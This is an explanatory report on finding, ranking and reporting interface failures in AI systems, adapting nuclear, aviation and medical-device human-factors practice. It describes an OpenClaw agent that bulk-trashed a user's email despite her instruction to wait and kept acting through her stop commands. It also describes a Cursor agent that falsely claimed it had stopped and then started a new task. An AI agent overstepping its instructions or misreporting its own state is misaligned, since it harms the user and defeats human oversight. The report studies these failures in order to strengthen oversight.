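# Reporting and ranking human-machine interface failures in AI systems used by human operators

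## What an interface failure is and how it differs from a model error

A human-machine interface consists of the screens, alarms and controls through which people follow what a system is doing and direct it. In many AI products, a chat window serves all these purposes. An operator is someone who supervises an AI system, directs it or acts on its output while working or driving. An interface failure occurs when what the system showed, hid, asked or accepted made a competent operator likely to misjudge or mishandle it. US regulators have required nuclear plants to look for such failures in their control rooms since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and there are parallels in medical devices and road vehicles. AI developers and the organisations that deploy their systems have so far adopted only parts of this procedure.

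In a small, well-documented case from February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began trashing Summer Yue's email in bulk without her approval. Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had connected her email to the open-source agent, which runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. She had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the incident, with a description of her screenshot. One command carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages already on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that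 hosted it and shut it down there.

Yue said the same instruction had worked well on a "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises the older part of a conversation to free space for the model. The summary left out her instruction to wait. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, she called moving from the small inbox to the full one a "rookie mistake".

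### Three failures in one evening

Public accounts of the case tend to settle on one cause. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, attributes the whole incident to an AI malfunction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists Yue both as a deployer of the system and as one of the people it harmed. The two also differ on the damage. According to the OECD entry, the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while according to the database it attempted to delete them. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, comes closer to the interface by asking why the existing human oversight failed. Part of Huang's answer is that the software never treated Yue's condition as durable.

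At least three things went wrong, and they need different repairs.

There was a model error, meaning a wrong output or action of the AI itself, whatever the operator could see of it. The agent deleted mail that it had instructions to leave alone. A perfect display would not have made that action right. (Strictly, the software around the language model dropped the instruction and the model then acted on what was left. An operator deals with the two as one system, so both belong under this heading.)

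The stop commands failed for a different reason. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows the older version, in which a chat message halted a run only if it was the command "/stop" or consisted entirely of one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt). None of the messages Yue typed matched, including "STOP OPENCLAW", though "STOP" alone would have.

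This explanation of her case is an inference, since her version of the software is unknown and the release notes do not mention her. But the inference is strong, because the revised list contains two of her three commands word for word, "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the notes for the next release, by OpenClaw (2026), add the third, "do not do that". The update feed of OpenClaw (2026) dates the release to 25 February, two days after Willison's post.

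When a message typed during a run fails to match, OpenClaw by default adds it to that run the next time it calls the model, according to the current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. If the same default applied in February, the model received Yue's unmatched commands as further remarks to take into account, although she meant them to stop the run.

Finally, there was use error, which is an operator's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result neither the operator nor the designer intended. Yue gave the agent her full inbox after trying it on a small one, and she typed stop commands that the program did not recognise. The term assigns no blame, which matters here because it is hard to fault her for typing those commands.

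### A test for telling them apart

Interface failure and use error are easy to confuse because an interface failure usually comes to light through a use error. It helps to ask whether another competent operator, seeing the same screen, would probably have done the same. If so, the cause lies in the interface, and correcting the operator won't keep the next person from making the same error. If most others would have acted differently, training, fatigue or staffing is a more likely cause.

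The answer differs for different moments of Yue's evening. Almost anyone watching their mail disappear would type something like "STOP OPENCLAW", so this use error counts as an interface failure. Her failure to notice that the instruction had gone probably counts as one too, since nothing in Willison's description of the screenshot indicates a compaction. OpenClaw did have a "/status" command that reported how much of the conversation space a session had used, but an operator had to think to run it.

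The move to the full inbox is harder to classify. Someone who knew about compaction might have enlarged the trial in stages. But most people would take a successful trial as permission to go on, and a small trial could not reveal a fault that appears only at a larger scale. Yue's phrase "rookie mistake" doesn't settle the question, because people often blame themselves for errors that a design made likely.

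Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California whom Ahmed quotes, used a rough version of the same test when she argued that if Meta's head of AI safety has problems with an agent, everyone has to ask how to test such systems. Her argument has some merit, but it relies on one person, and an expert in alignment research isn't necessarily experienced with OpenClaw. A better way to answer the question is to show several representative operators the same screen and observe what they do.

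The test needs a record of what the screen showed, and Yue's case is unusual in having one. Hindsight also makes the right action look more obvious than it was. Finally, the test cannot detect a model error. That requires asking whether the AI's output or action would still have been wrong if the operator had seen everything.

Two complaints from users of other coding tools help distinguish interface failures from model errors. In *[Antigravity IDE / Agent Execution] Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, a user of Google's Antigravity reports finding no working stop button while a command was running. A typed request to stop produced only a notice that the program had not yet processed the previous input. By this account, the problem was an interface failure, because it could have happened without any model error and any operator would have had the same problem.

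A thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, describes an agent that reported "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and then immediately began a new task. The false statement was a model error, and it was also an interface failure because it served as the operator's reading of the system's state. A chat agent, unlike a pressure gauge, does something close to writing its own reading in prose, so model errors and interface failures overlap more in AI systems than in a control room.

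The distinction matters most when someone has to fix a failure. OpenClaw's longer list of phrases addresses the interface failure but not compaction. Even the interface repair is partial because, according to the release notes, the program still matches only whole messages. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the documented list, and "wait", one of the original six words, no longer appears there. For background processes, the help page's instructions are to ask the agent to end them, so the operator has to rely on the same agent that needs stopping.

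### Basic concepts

Human-factors engineering, which fits systems to the abilities and limits of the people who run them, has settled terms for what goes wrong between an operator and a machine. The definitions of situation awareness and workload below follow the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, a manual that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2012 for its own reviewers.

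- Situation awareness is how closely the operator's understanding of the system matches its actual state and likely next state. Yue lost it when the agent dropped her instruction, and began to regain it when she read the deletion commands.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. A programmer shows it by approving an agent's code because the agent's plan looked sensible.
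- Workload is the sum of the physical, mental and other demands that tasks place on the operator. Someone who has to follow an agent's reasoning, tool calls and file changes while doing a job of their own carries more of it than someone who checks a single risk score.
- Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts as though the system were in one mode while it is in another. OpenClaw can either abort a run when a new message arrives or hold the message until the run ends, so an operator who has the wrong setting in mind will send a correction and watch the old task continue.
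- Use error has its definition above. A plain example is a driver who presses the accelerator while meaning to brake.

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that long use of automation erodes the skills and attention that review requires. High workload then increases automation bias and reduces situation awareness. Repeated approval prompts make this worse because users stop reading what they approve. Much of the paper's case rests on older automation research and developers' self-reports, so the claim that AI agents erode these abilities over time is more a reasonable concern than a measured effect. The more immediate claim that agents produce more material than a reviewer can follow needs less proof.

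### From Three Mile Island to a working sequence

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, so the operators believed the valve had closed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s task force on the accident then required plant owners to review their control rooms against human-factors guidelines, correct significant deficiencies and report their methods and results. Plants already running had to make quick changes by September 1981 and slower ones by April 1982. *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980), written by NRC contractors, supplied a review procedure that the contractors tried out in nine control rooms. They borrowed guidelines from military and aerospace work because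 none had been written specifically for nuclear control rooms. The guide calls each departure from a guideline a "human engineering discrepancy", a term the NRC's 2012 manual still uses.

A reviewer should record a discrepancy even if it has not caused an error. Mallory and colleagues illustrate their checklist with an operator who explains that when the pointer on a certain meter reads 120 volts, the system is running at 480. The meter works and the operator knows how to interpret it, but an operator under pressure might take the reading literally. Whether the discrepancy is worth fixing is a separate judgement, and the guide reserves the word "serious" for problems that could jeopardise an operator's performance of a safety-related task.

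Their procedure has five stages: plan the evaluation, find the discrepancies, assess how each affects safety and reliability, write the reports, and develop corrections. The NRC's later manual adds an explicit check that the corrections are acceptable. If reports from daily use are included, the work has six steps. The public evidence supports what follows, though AI companies may do more of this work than they publish.

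1. Find. Nuclear reviewers compare the interface with guidelines and with the needs of each task, and they watch operators work on the complete system. For AI this is largely a practice to carry over. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers of agents mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Huang cites an index of 30 leading agents in which 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations, though a safety evaluation is not an interface test and a company may run tests that it does not disclose.
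2. Report. This one is established for AI. Users post complaints on developers' forums, and public incident databases collect cases from the press.
3. Record. Software projects keep numbered lists of faults and changes, and OpenClaw's release notes give the stop-phrase fix a number. A discrepancy register, the controlled list that follows each interface problem until somebody closes it, comes from nuclear practice.
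4. Rank. Nuclear practice ranks a discrepancy by its safety significance, meaning how much it could contribute to harm given the task and the system it affects. AI developers set priorities too, but on looser grounds. The reply in the Cursor thread calls the false "Stopped" message a critical bug, then offers to seek a higher priority if it keeps happening. That is ranking by recurrence, and a rare failure of a stop control can matter more than a common nuisance. Ranking by consequence is carried over.
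5. Redesign. AI developers plainly do this, and quickly. OpenClaw shipped new stop phrases within days, whereas a nuclear plant might have needed a year or more to move a switch.
6. Check. OpenClaw's change includes an automated test that the program recognises 23 ways of typing a stop command. The test establishes that the program matches its list. Whether frightened people type the phrases on that list is something only a trial with operators can answer, and a validation test of that kind, with realistic tasks and criteria set beforehand, is again carried over from other industries.

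## Usability review and operator tests before deployment

An organisation can look for interface failures before anyone relies on a system, using methods that need very different amounts of time, staff and equipment. Two or three specialists can compare an interface with written guidelines in an afternoon. A nuclear plant that tests a new control room needs a full simulator, several crews of licensed operators and a team of testers who took no part in the design. Nuclear reviewers expect both kinds of evaluation, and they expect the plant to fix the significant discrepancies found by the simpler methods before it runs the simulator tests.

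In engineering, "verification" checks a design against a standard, and "validation" tests how people perform with it. Boring writes in *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* that either can happen while a design is still changing. In his example, evaluations take place when the design is 30%, 70% and 100% complete. At 30% there are only static screens to show people, but by 70% there is a working prototype, and faults are still fairly cheap to fix.

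### Expert review against written guidelines

The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), whose third revision came out in 2020, is the checklist for US control rooms. Its 14 sections cover topics including labels, colours, alarms, automation and interfaces that have partly failed. Each guideline has a number, a title, a criterion and a code for its source document, and many have notes on how to apply them. Under guideline 1.1-1, for example, messages, controls and data should each have a standard place across displays.

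The reviewer starts from an inventory of the displays and controls, with photographs or screenshots, and picks the guidelines that apply to them. The reviewer then rates each item "acceptable" or "discrepant" on each guideline. Under the NRC's 2012 manual, an item is acceptable only if every instance complies fully; otherwise, the reviewer notes where it falls short. A formatting mistake in one display is also a reason to check other displays for the same mistake. The review produces a list of discrepancies, which may be long. NUREG-0700 criteria are not requirements, so a plant can justify departing from them.

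Parts of NUREG-0700 would apply to AI products with some adaptation, particularly the sections on automation and on system messages and prompts. An appendix offers general principles for designs that the detailed guidelines don't cover.

Expert review against checklists is also an established practice among AI developers. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research into 18 guidelines. Several are relevant to oversight, such as "Support efficient dismissal", "Make clear why the system did what it did" and "Notify users about changes". To test the list, 49 practitioners looked for examples of each guideline in AI features of 20 popular products, and reported 313 applications and 277 violations. The guideline on explaining the system's behaviour had one of the highest counts of violations, despite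 the large amount of research on explanation.

These guidelines are now mostly of historical interest. The features used to test them recommended songs, planned routes, completed words and set reminders. Users could usually scroll past a suggestion they disliked, and none of the features could delete everything in an inbox. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page still offers design examples and a workbook for planning which guidelines to apply.

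*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed 14 principles for agents, drawn from 106 papers. Under the principle "Negotiate Shared Control", an agent should always give users an explicit way to override it. Three evaluators spent about an hour and a half on each of nine deployed agents, first as newcomers and then as returning users, and rated each principle from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged +1.14 and Claude Code +0.43, while the companion app Character.ai averaged −0.36. Across all the agents, the principle of preventing unhealthy dependency scored −1.22.

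Those averages deserve little weight. The evaluators seem to have helped write the principles, and the published chart gives one evaluator's rating in each cell, so a reader can't tell whether a second person would have agreed. An average is also of little use to whoever has to fix a problem. The concrete examples that the evaluators recorded beside their ratings are closer to what a discrepancy register needs. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) has a template for reviewing the features through which users give feedback on an AI's outputs. It at least keeps ratings and specific observations together, with columns for a rating, issues, positive aspects and recommendations.

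An expert who reviews an interface alone at a desk also misses problems that appear only in real use. Some of the practitioners who worked with Amershi and colleagues said that two guidelines were hard to judge in a single session: whether the system does less when it is in doubt, and whether it changes cautiously over time. Both matter a great deal for oversight. In the OpenClaw case, an expert who typed "stop" into the older version would have seen the run end and would probably have marked the stop control as acceptable. The problem appeared when a user who was watching her email disappear typed "STOP OPENCLAW" instead.

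### How little two reviewers' lists overlap

Two experts who review the same interface usually report different lists of problems, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed 11 studies and measured agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems both reported, divided by the number either reported. If two people list ten problems each and share two, they have listed 18 different problems, so their agreement is 2/18, or 11%. The average agreement between pairs ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies.

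The effect persists in tests with users, because someone still has to decide what counts as a problem. In *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (Molich et al., 2004), nine organisations each tested Hotmail, Microsoft's email website. They reported 310 different problems, 232 of which (75%) each appeared on only one organisation's list. Only two problems appeared on six or more lists.

The data from Amershi and colleagues suggest the same thing. They aimed for two or three evaluators per product and removed 55 duplicates, where evaluators had given the same example for the same product. That left 679 distinct examples, excluding cases where a guideline did not apply. This is weak evidence about overlap, since the evaluators had to supply examples, not complete lists. The evaluators also disagreed on substance. One saw no room for bias in a navigation app "unless users are biased against fastest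 route". Another, reviewing the same kind of product, objected that it assumed every walker was healthy.

Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute disagreement between reviewers to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. The nuclear method removes some of this vagueness by fixing the tasks in advance and requiring a yes or no answer for each guideline, which should make reviewers' findings more consistent. A remedy that takes less effort is to have several people review the interface separately and merge their lists. Reviewers also disagree about how severe a problem is, which affects ranking. A problem's absence from one expert's list is poor evidence that the interface doesn't have it.

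### Task support verification

An interface can satisfy every guideline on layout and wording and still lack something the operator needs. Task support verification is a check for such gaps. The reviewer uses an analysis of the operators' tasks to list the information, alarms and controls that each task requires, then compares the list with the inventory of the interface. The NRC puts this check before the comparison with guidelines, although this check takes more work because it requires a task analysis.

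An interface can fail in three ways. A display or control that the task needs may be missing. It may be present but unsuited to the task, like a gauge that shows the right quantity without enough precision. Or the interface may contain something that no task needs, which counts as a discrepancy because clutter can distract operators from the right display. The manual advises caution about removing apparent clutter, since the analysis may have overlooked the task it serves.

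For AI systems this practice is carried over, and published examples are hard to find. Applied to the email task that Summer Yue gave OpenClaw, and going by the public record of the case, it would look something like this:

| Moment in the task | What the operator needs | What the interface supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the inbox | Confirmation that the instruction to wait still applies | Apparently no notice that compaction had removed it |
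| Watching the agent work | A view of each deletion in time to object | Commands in the chat as the agent issued them |
| Halting the agent from a phone | A stop command in the words people use under stress | A stop only for "/stop" or one of six words typed alone |

An hour of this would probably have exposed the missing notice, which a reviewer with a list of general guidelines could easily overlook. But the check shows only that something is available. If the analyst had written "the operator can find out how full the conversation is", the "/status" command would have satisfied the check, even though an operator has to think of using it. An operator who does use it sees how much space is in use, but still can't tell whether a particular instruction has survived.

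The method also depends on a good task analysis. A control room has a known set of tasks, many with written procedures, but the developer of a general-purpose agent can't list everything customers will do with it. Much of the analysis therefore falls to the deploying organisation, which at least knows what it wants the agent for. For example, a hospital that uses an agent to draft discharge letters can write down what the signing doctor needs to see.

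### The validation test

The validation test puts operators to work on the complete system, because operators who have everything they need may still fail to put it together in time. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, in *Integrated System Validation*, the technical basis for the NRC's method, explain that showing each component is reliable isn't enough, because the performance of a complex system emerges from how its parts, including the people, work together. The test therefore has to support an inference from performance in the simulator to performance in the plant. They divide this into four questions: whether the tested system represents the real one, whether the measures cover the performance that matters, whether the test procedure distorted the results, and whether the data support the conclusion.

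Much of the effort goes into choosing the scenarios. The NRC wants a sample that covers normal operation, accidents, and failures of instruments and displays. It should include every human action that the plant's safety analysis treats as important, tasks that have caused trouble before, and the monitoring of risk-important automatic systems. Some scenarios should fall outside the written procedures. The manual's example is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have also failed. The remaining symptoms have other possible explanations, so the operators have to use their understanding of the plant to work out the cause. The manual also warns against filling the sample with scenarios that will probably end well, are easy to run, or look like textbook cases.

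Testers write each scenario out in enough detail to repeat it exactly, including the starting conditions, the timing of each failure and the answers that a colleague on the telephone will give. Then come rules about people:

- The testers may work for the same organisation as the designers, but they should never have belonged to the design team.
- The participants should be the kind of people who will do the job, which for a control room means licensed operators rather than engineers or trainers. Nobody should take part who works for the design organisation, who joined an earlier evaluation, or whom the plant picked as a good performer.
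- Participants train until their performance is stable, but they don't rehearse the test scenarios.
- A pilot run with other participants comes first, to find faults in the test itself.

A pass/fail measure determines whether the design is acceptable, and a diagnostic measure helps explain what happened. In a test of an email agent, a pass/fail measure might be whether the operator stops a wrong deletion before the agent has removed more than a set number of messages. Diagnostic measures might be what the operator believed the agent was doing at that moment and how heavy the workload felt. Each measure needs a criterion and a reason for that criterion. The criterion can come from an engineering requirement, a system that people already accept, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgement. AI deployers will rarely have an engineering requirement, but many could use the existing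 way of doing the job as a benchmark.

The manual also calls for a margin of error, because performance may vary somewhat more in real work than it did in the test. If the criterion is 60 seconds and the slowest crew in the test takes 58, the design meets the criterion, but some crews may still take longer than 60 seconds in real work. People other than the original analysts check the analysis. Any unmet criterion becomes a discrepancy, and the plant has to resolve discrepancies from pass/fail measures before the design is accepted.

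Usability review and operator testing before deployment is the most demanding method available, but *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms* (Boring and Lau, 2015) describes practical limits that undermine its conclusions. Few crews are available because they have a plant to run. Simulator studies typically need more than ten data points per condition to show a medium-sized difference, and the number of possible scenarios is practically infinite. The test comes at the end, when changes are most expensive, so designers may treat it as a rubber stamp. Requiring independent evaluators can also exclude the engineers who know the system best, who are often the people who could write the most searching scenarios. Boring and Lau would keep the final test but add cheap, frequent trials during design, and they would like licensing reviews to give credit for those trials.

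AI developers have only versions of this method adapted from other fields, but their job is easier in some ways. Their product is software, so they can run tests on the real interface, using invented emails or patient records. Representative users of an office agent are also far easier to recruit than reactor crews.

### What 15 participants can reveal

The medical-device industry runs a smaller test of the same kind. In its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to have representative users perform the critical tasks on the final device in realistic conditions, after training similar to what real users would receive. It recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. The FDA sets no general pass mark.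 Manufacturers examine the use errors and difficulties that occur, interview the participants about them, and judge whether the design contributed and what harm could follow.

The guidance supports this number partly with an experiment that Laura Faulkner published in 2003. She tested 60 people on one system, then drew random samples from them to see how many of the known problems each sample revealed. Samples of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%. With samples of 15, the average was 97% and the worst was 90%. These figures are reassuring, but they cover only problems that appeared among those 60 people.

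A simple formula estimates how likely a small test is to miss a problem. Suppose the problem affects a proportion p of users and n participants take the test independently. Each participant has a probability 1 − p of not encountering the problem, so none of them encounters it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that it appears at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Participants | Problem affects 10% of users | 5% | 1% |
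|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 60 | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 300 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |

A test with 15 participants will probably reveal a problem that affects one user in ten but miss one that affects one in a hundred. Even Faulkner's 60 participants had less than an even chance of revealing a problem that rare. If none of the 15 has a particular problem, the formula shows that it could still affect up to 18% of users, at the usual 95% confidence level.

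These figures are optimistic because they assume that observers notice every problem that occurs, which they won't, given the evaluator effect. If they recognise a problem only half the time it occurs, one that affects 10% of users is as hard to find as one that affects 5%, and its chance of being listed falls from 0.79 to 0.54.

A test with 15 participants is enough to catch common problems, which most clearly indicate a fault in the design. But it gives little protection against rare use errors on critical tasks. Usability reviews help with these errors because a reviewer who compares the interface with the task can spot a missing warning before anyone needs it.

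### Planting model errors in the test

An operator's most important job is often to notice when the AI is wrong, but an ordinary trial may give participants no chance to do it. Suppose that the AI makes a serious mistake in one session out of 200, and that half of all operators would miss it. In a test with 15 participants, one session each, there is a 7% chance that anyone encounters the mistake and a 4% chance that the testers see anyone miss it. The trial would almost certainly go well, but the testers would learn almost nothing about how well operators catch the AI's mistakes.

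Testers therefore need to plant the error. If every participant faces it, testers can learn from the same 15 sessions whether about half of them miss it or hardly any do. The NRC similarly expects control-room tests to include failed instruments and displays, as well as situations designed to provoke human error, so that testers can see whether people recover. Planting model errors extends that practice to AI. Developers can measure how often the AI errs separately, using many automated runs and no operators.

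The planted errors should resemble those the system makes in use, because an error that anyone would spot tests very little. Past incidents are a good source. Testers could have an agent lose a standing instruction halfway through a long task, or announce that it has stopped and then carry on, as the Cursor agent did. They could also plant a summary that makes the agent's poor work look sound. Some sessions should contain no errors, because an operator who halts the agent every few minutes will catch every planted mistake and still do the job badly.

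Operator tests are hard to repeat because a live model may not make the planned mistake at the right time. Testers can script the agent's outputs so that every participant sees the same thing, but the script fails once someone asks an unexpected question. A workable compromise is to run the real model and have the test software insert the error at a fixed point.

People also check more carefully when they expect errors. Participants who meet a mistake in three sessions out of four will soon check everything, which they wouldn't do after a month of uneventful work. The NRC's manual recommends scenarios in which a burst of signals follows a long quiet period, and an AI test could similarly place the error late in a long, routine session. Even so, participants who know they are being watched probably try harder than usual, so the share of planted errors they catch is best treated as an upper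 estimate of the share operators will catch at work.

### How long a result holds

AI systems behave less consistently than conventional control panels, which work the same way after testing unless somebody modifies them. Amershi and colleagues observed in 2019 that AI systems can respond differently to the same input after a model update or from one user to the next. Today's language models can also vary between runs of the same version. Testers can manage this last kind of variation by running each scenario several times and including the worst outputs among those they show to operators.

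Updates are harder to deal with. According to O'Hara and colleagues, how well test results apply to real work depends on how well the tested system represents the one in use. An update makes the tested system less representative, even if every button stays where it was. The NRC treats plant modifications similarly. It expects a review of validation whenever a modification may change the operators' tasks or the demands on them, even if the displays stay the same, but allows that a minor change may not need a new test.

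An update that makes the model more accurate may still cause problems for operators. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which people coped better with an agent whose errors were predictable than with one that was merely more accurate, because they could learn where it went wrong and compensate. An update can reduce the number of errors but move the remaining ones to places where operators have learned not to look. Rarer errors may also lead operators to check less.

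A validation report for an AI system should list the model version, the deployer's instructions and settings, the interface version, and the changes that would put the result in doubt. Repeating the whole test after every update would be impractical, so the deployer needs a smaller set of scenarios to rerun after a change. The deployer also needs to know when a change has happened, so an organisation that accesses its model over the internet may need the provider to agree to give notice.

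## Collecting reports of failures in use

A test with 15 participants will probably miss a problem that affects one user in a hundred, so some interface failures are found only after people have started to rely on a system. Someone then has to notice the failure, think it worth reporting and tell a person who can act on it. Existing reporting channels vary widely in how much they record of what the operator saw, and without that information it is hard to tell an interface failure from a model error.

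| Channel | Who supplies the account | What it contains | The operator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports in aviation | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | A narrative of the event and its causes | Requested directly, in the reporter's own words |
| Reports to the FDA on medical devices | Mostly manufacturers, also hospitals | A description, device details, problem codes | A code for interface problems, and whatever the description includes |
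| Serious incidents under the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Details of the provider, the system and the incident | Not required by the Act's article on reporting |
| Databases built from the press | Journalists, then submitters and editors | Alleged developer, deployer, harmed parties, date | No dedicated field |
| System logs | The software itself | Prompts, outputs, actions, times | Messages sent to the operator, but seldom the screen |

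### Confidential reports from the people involved

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, then set up a reporting programme. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

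NASA staff on the Aviation Safety Reporting System may telephone a reporter for more detail. They then remove names and other identifying details before the report enters a public database. The FAA does not use these reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it may still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule by accident, filed a report within ten days, and has had no other violation in the past five years.

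Most of the form is blank space for a narrative. NASA asks reporters how the problem arose, how they discovered it, and what they perceived, judged and decided. These questions make the system well suited to finding interface failures, because a pilot who explains why she wrongly believed the autopilot was holding her altitude has often described the display that misled her. But each account is one person's memory of a stressful event, and nobody can ask the reporter further questions once NASA has removed the name.

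In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) draw on incident reporting in nine US industries and find that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. People who expect a fine won't volunteer their mistakes, but a regulator that promises not to punish anyone gives up a way to hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim suggest that an industry with both aims may need separate systems.

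They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether its purpose is learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- how close to harm an event must come before it counts
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

The choice of how close to harm a problem must come before it can be reported affects interface failures most. Wei and Heim distinguish hazards, which are conditions in the system, from near misses and events that did harm. Most discrepancies, in the nuclear industry's sense, are only hazards. The operator who knows that 120 on the meter means 480 volts has no incident to report, so an organisation that accepts only incident reports will never learn about the meter.

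Information about a failure is also spread among several people. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. In the OpenClaw case, explaining the failure requires information from both Summer Yue, who knew what she had typed, and the program's developers, who knew which words would stop a run.

A company that deploys AI could copy much of this at little cost. It could ask staff what they believed the system was doing, what on the screen gave them that impression, what they did next and how they found out they were wrong. A screenshot would help. The reports should probably go to someone other than the reporter's manager, just as pilots report to NASA rather than to the regulator that can penalize them.

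### Mandatory reports on medical devices

The FDA requires manufacturers to report within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Manufacturers have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries. Reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients.

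The reporter describes the event, identifies the device and who was operating it, and chooses from a list of problem codes. One group of codes covers problems with the human-device interface, and another covers problems with how someone used the device. Of the channels here, this one comes closest to having a field for interface failures. However, the person choosing the code usually works for the manufacturer and wasn't there for the event. If the hospital's complaint doesn't mention the screen, the manufacturer may have little basis for choosing between the two groups.

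In *More than algorithms*, Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 of these reports on devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. They classed 93% as problems with the device and 7% as problems with its use. Bad or missing input data contributed to 82% of the events. Overall, 16% of the reports described actual harm. Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm (ratio 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). These figures imply that roughly ten of about 18 use problems harmed someone, compared with about 13% of device problems.

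The reporting rules could explain much of why use problems appear four times as dangerous. A manufacturer must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. But if a nurse misreads a device that is working as designed and nobody is hurt, there is usually no duty to report it, because the device did not malfunction. Harmless use problems are therefore mostly missing from the data, which makes use problems as a whole look more dangerous.

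To see how large this effect could be, suppose that manufacturers report every harmful event and every harmless malfunction, but only one in eight harmless use problems. The eight unharmed patients in the reports would then represent 64, and 10 out of 74 use problems, or about 14%, would have caused harm, almost the same share as for device problems. The one-in-eight figure is invented, but nothing in the reports rules it out.

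The study by Lyell and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers devices from before today's language models became widespread. It remains useful because it shows that readers can separate use problems from device problems by reading the narratives, even when the sample is too skewed to determine how dangerous each kind is. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the FDA's system isn't adequate for assessing the safety of AI devices.

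### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system has to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider. The report is due as soon as the provider finds a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than:

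- 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident
- 10 days if somebody has died
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement

A provider can meet these limits with an incomplete first report and fill in the details later.

The Act as adopted covers only incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to harm, so near misses fall outside the reporting duty. The word "indirectly" could cover an interface failure in which the AI's output was correct but the display misled the person who acted on it. Olarte Moure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, another law firm's summary, goes beyond the adopted text by including systems that "may cause" harm.

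According to Olarte Moure, the European Commission's draft reporting template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. Article 73 does not require providers to describe what the operator saw. A provider could include this in its account of the incident, but often won't know it unless the deployer has kept a record.

It is hard to say when these requirements become binding, but formally Article 73 already applies. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the date. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and postpones only certain parts, none of which include Article 73.

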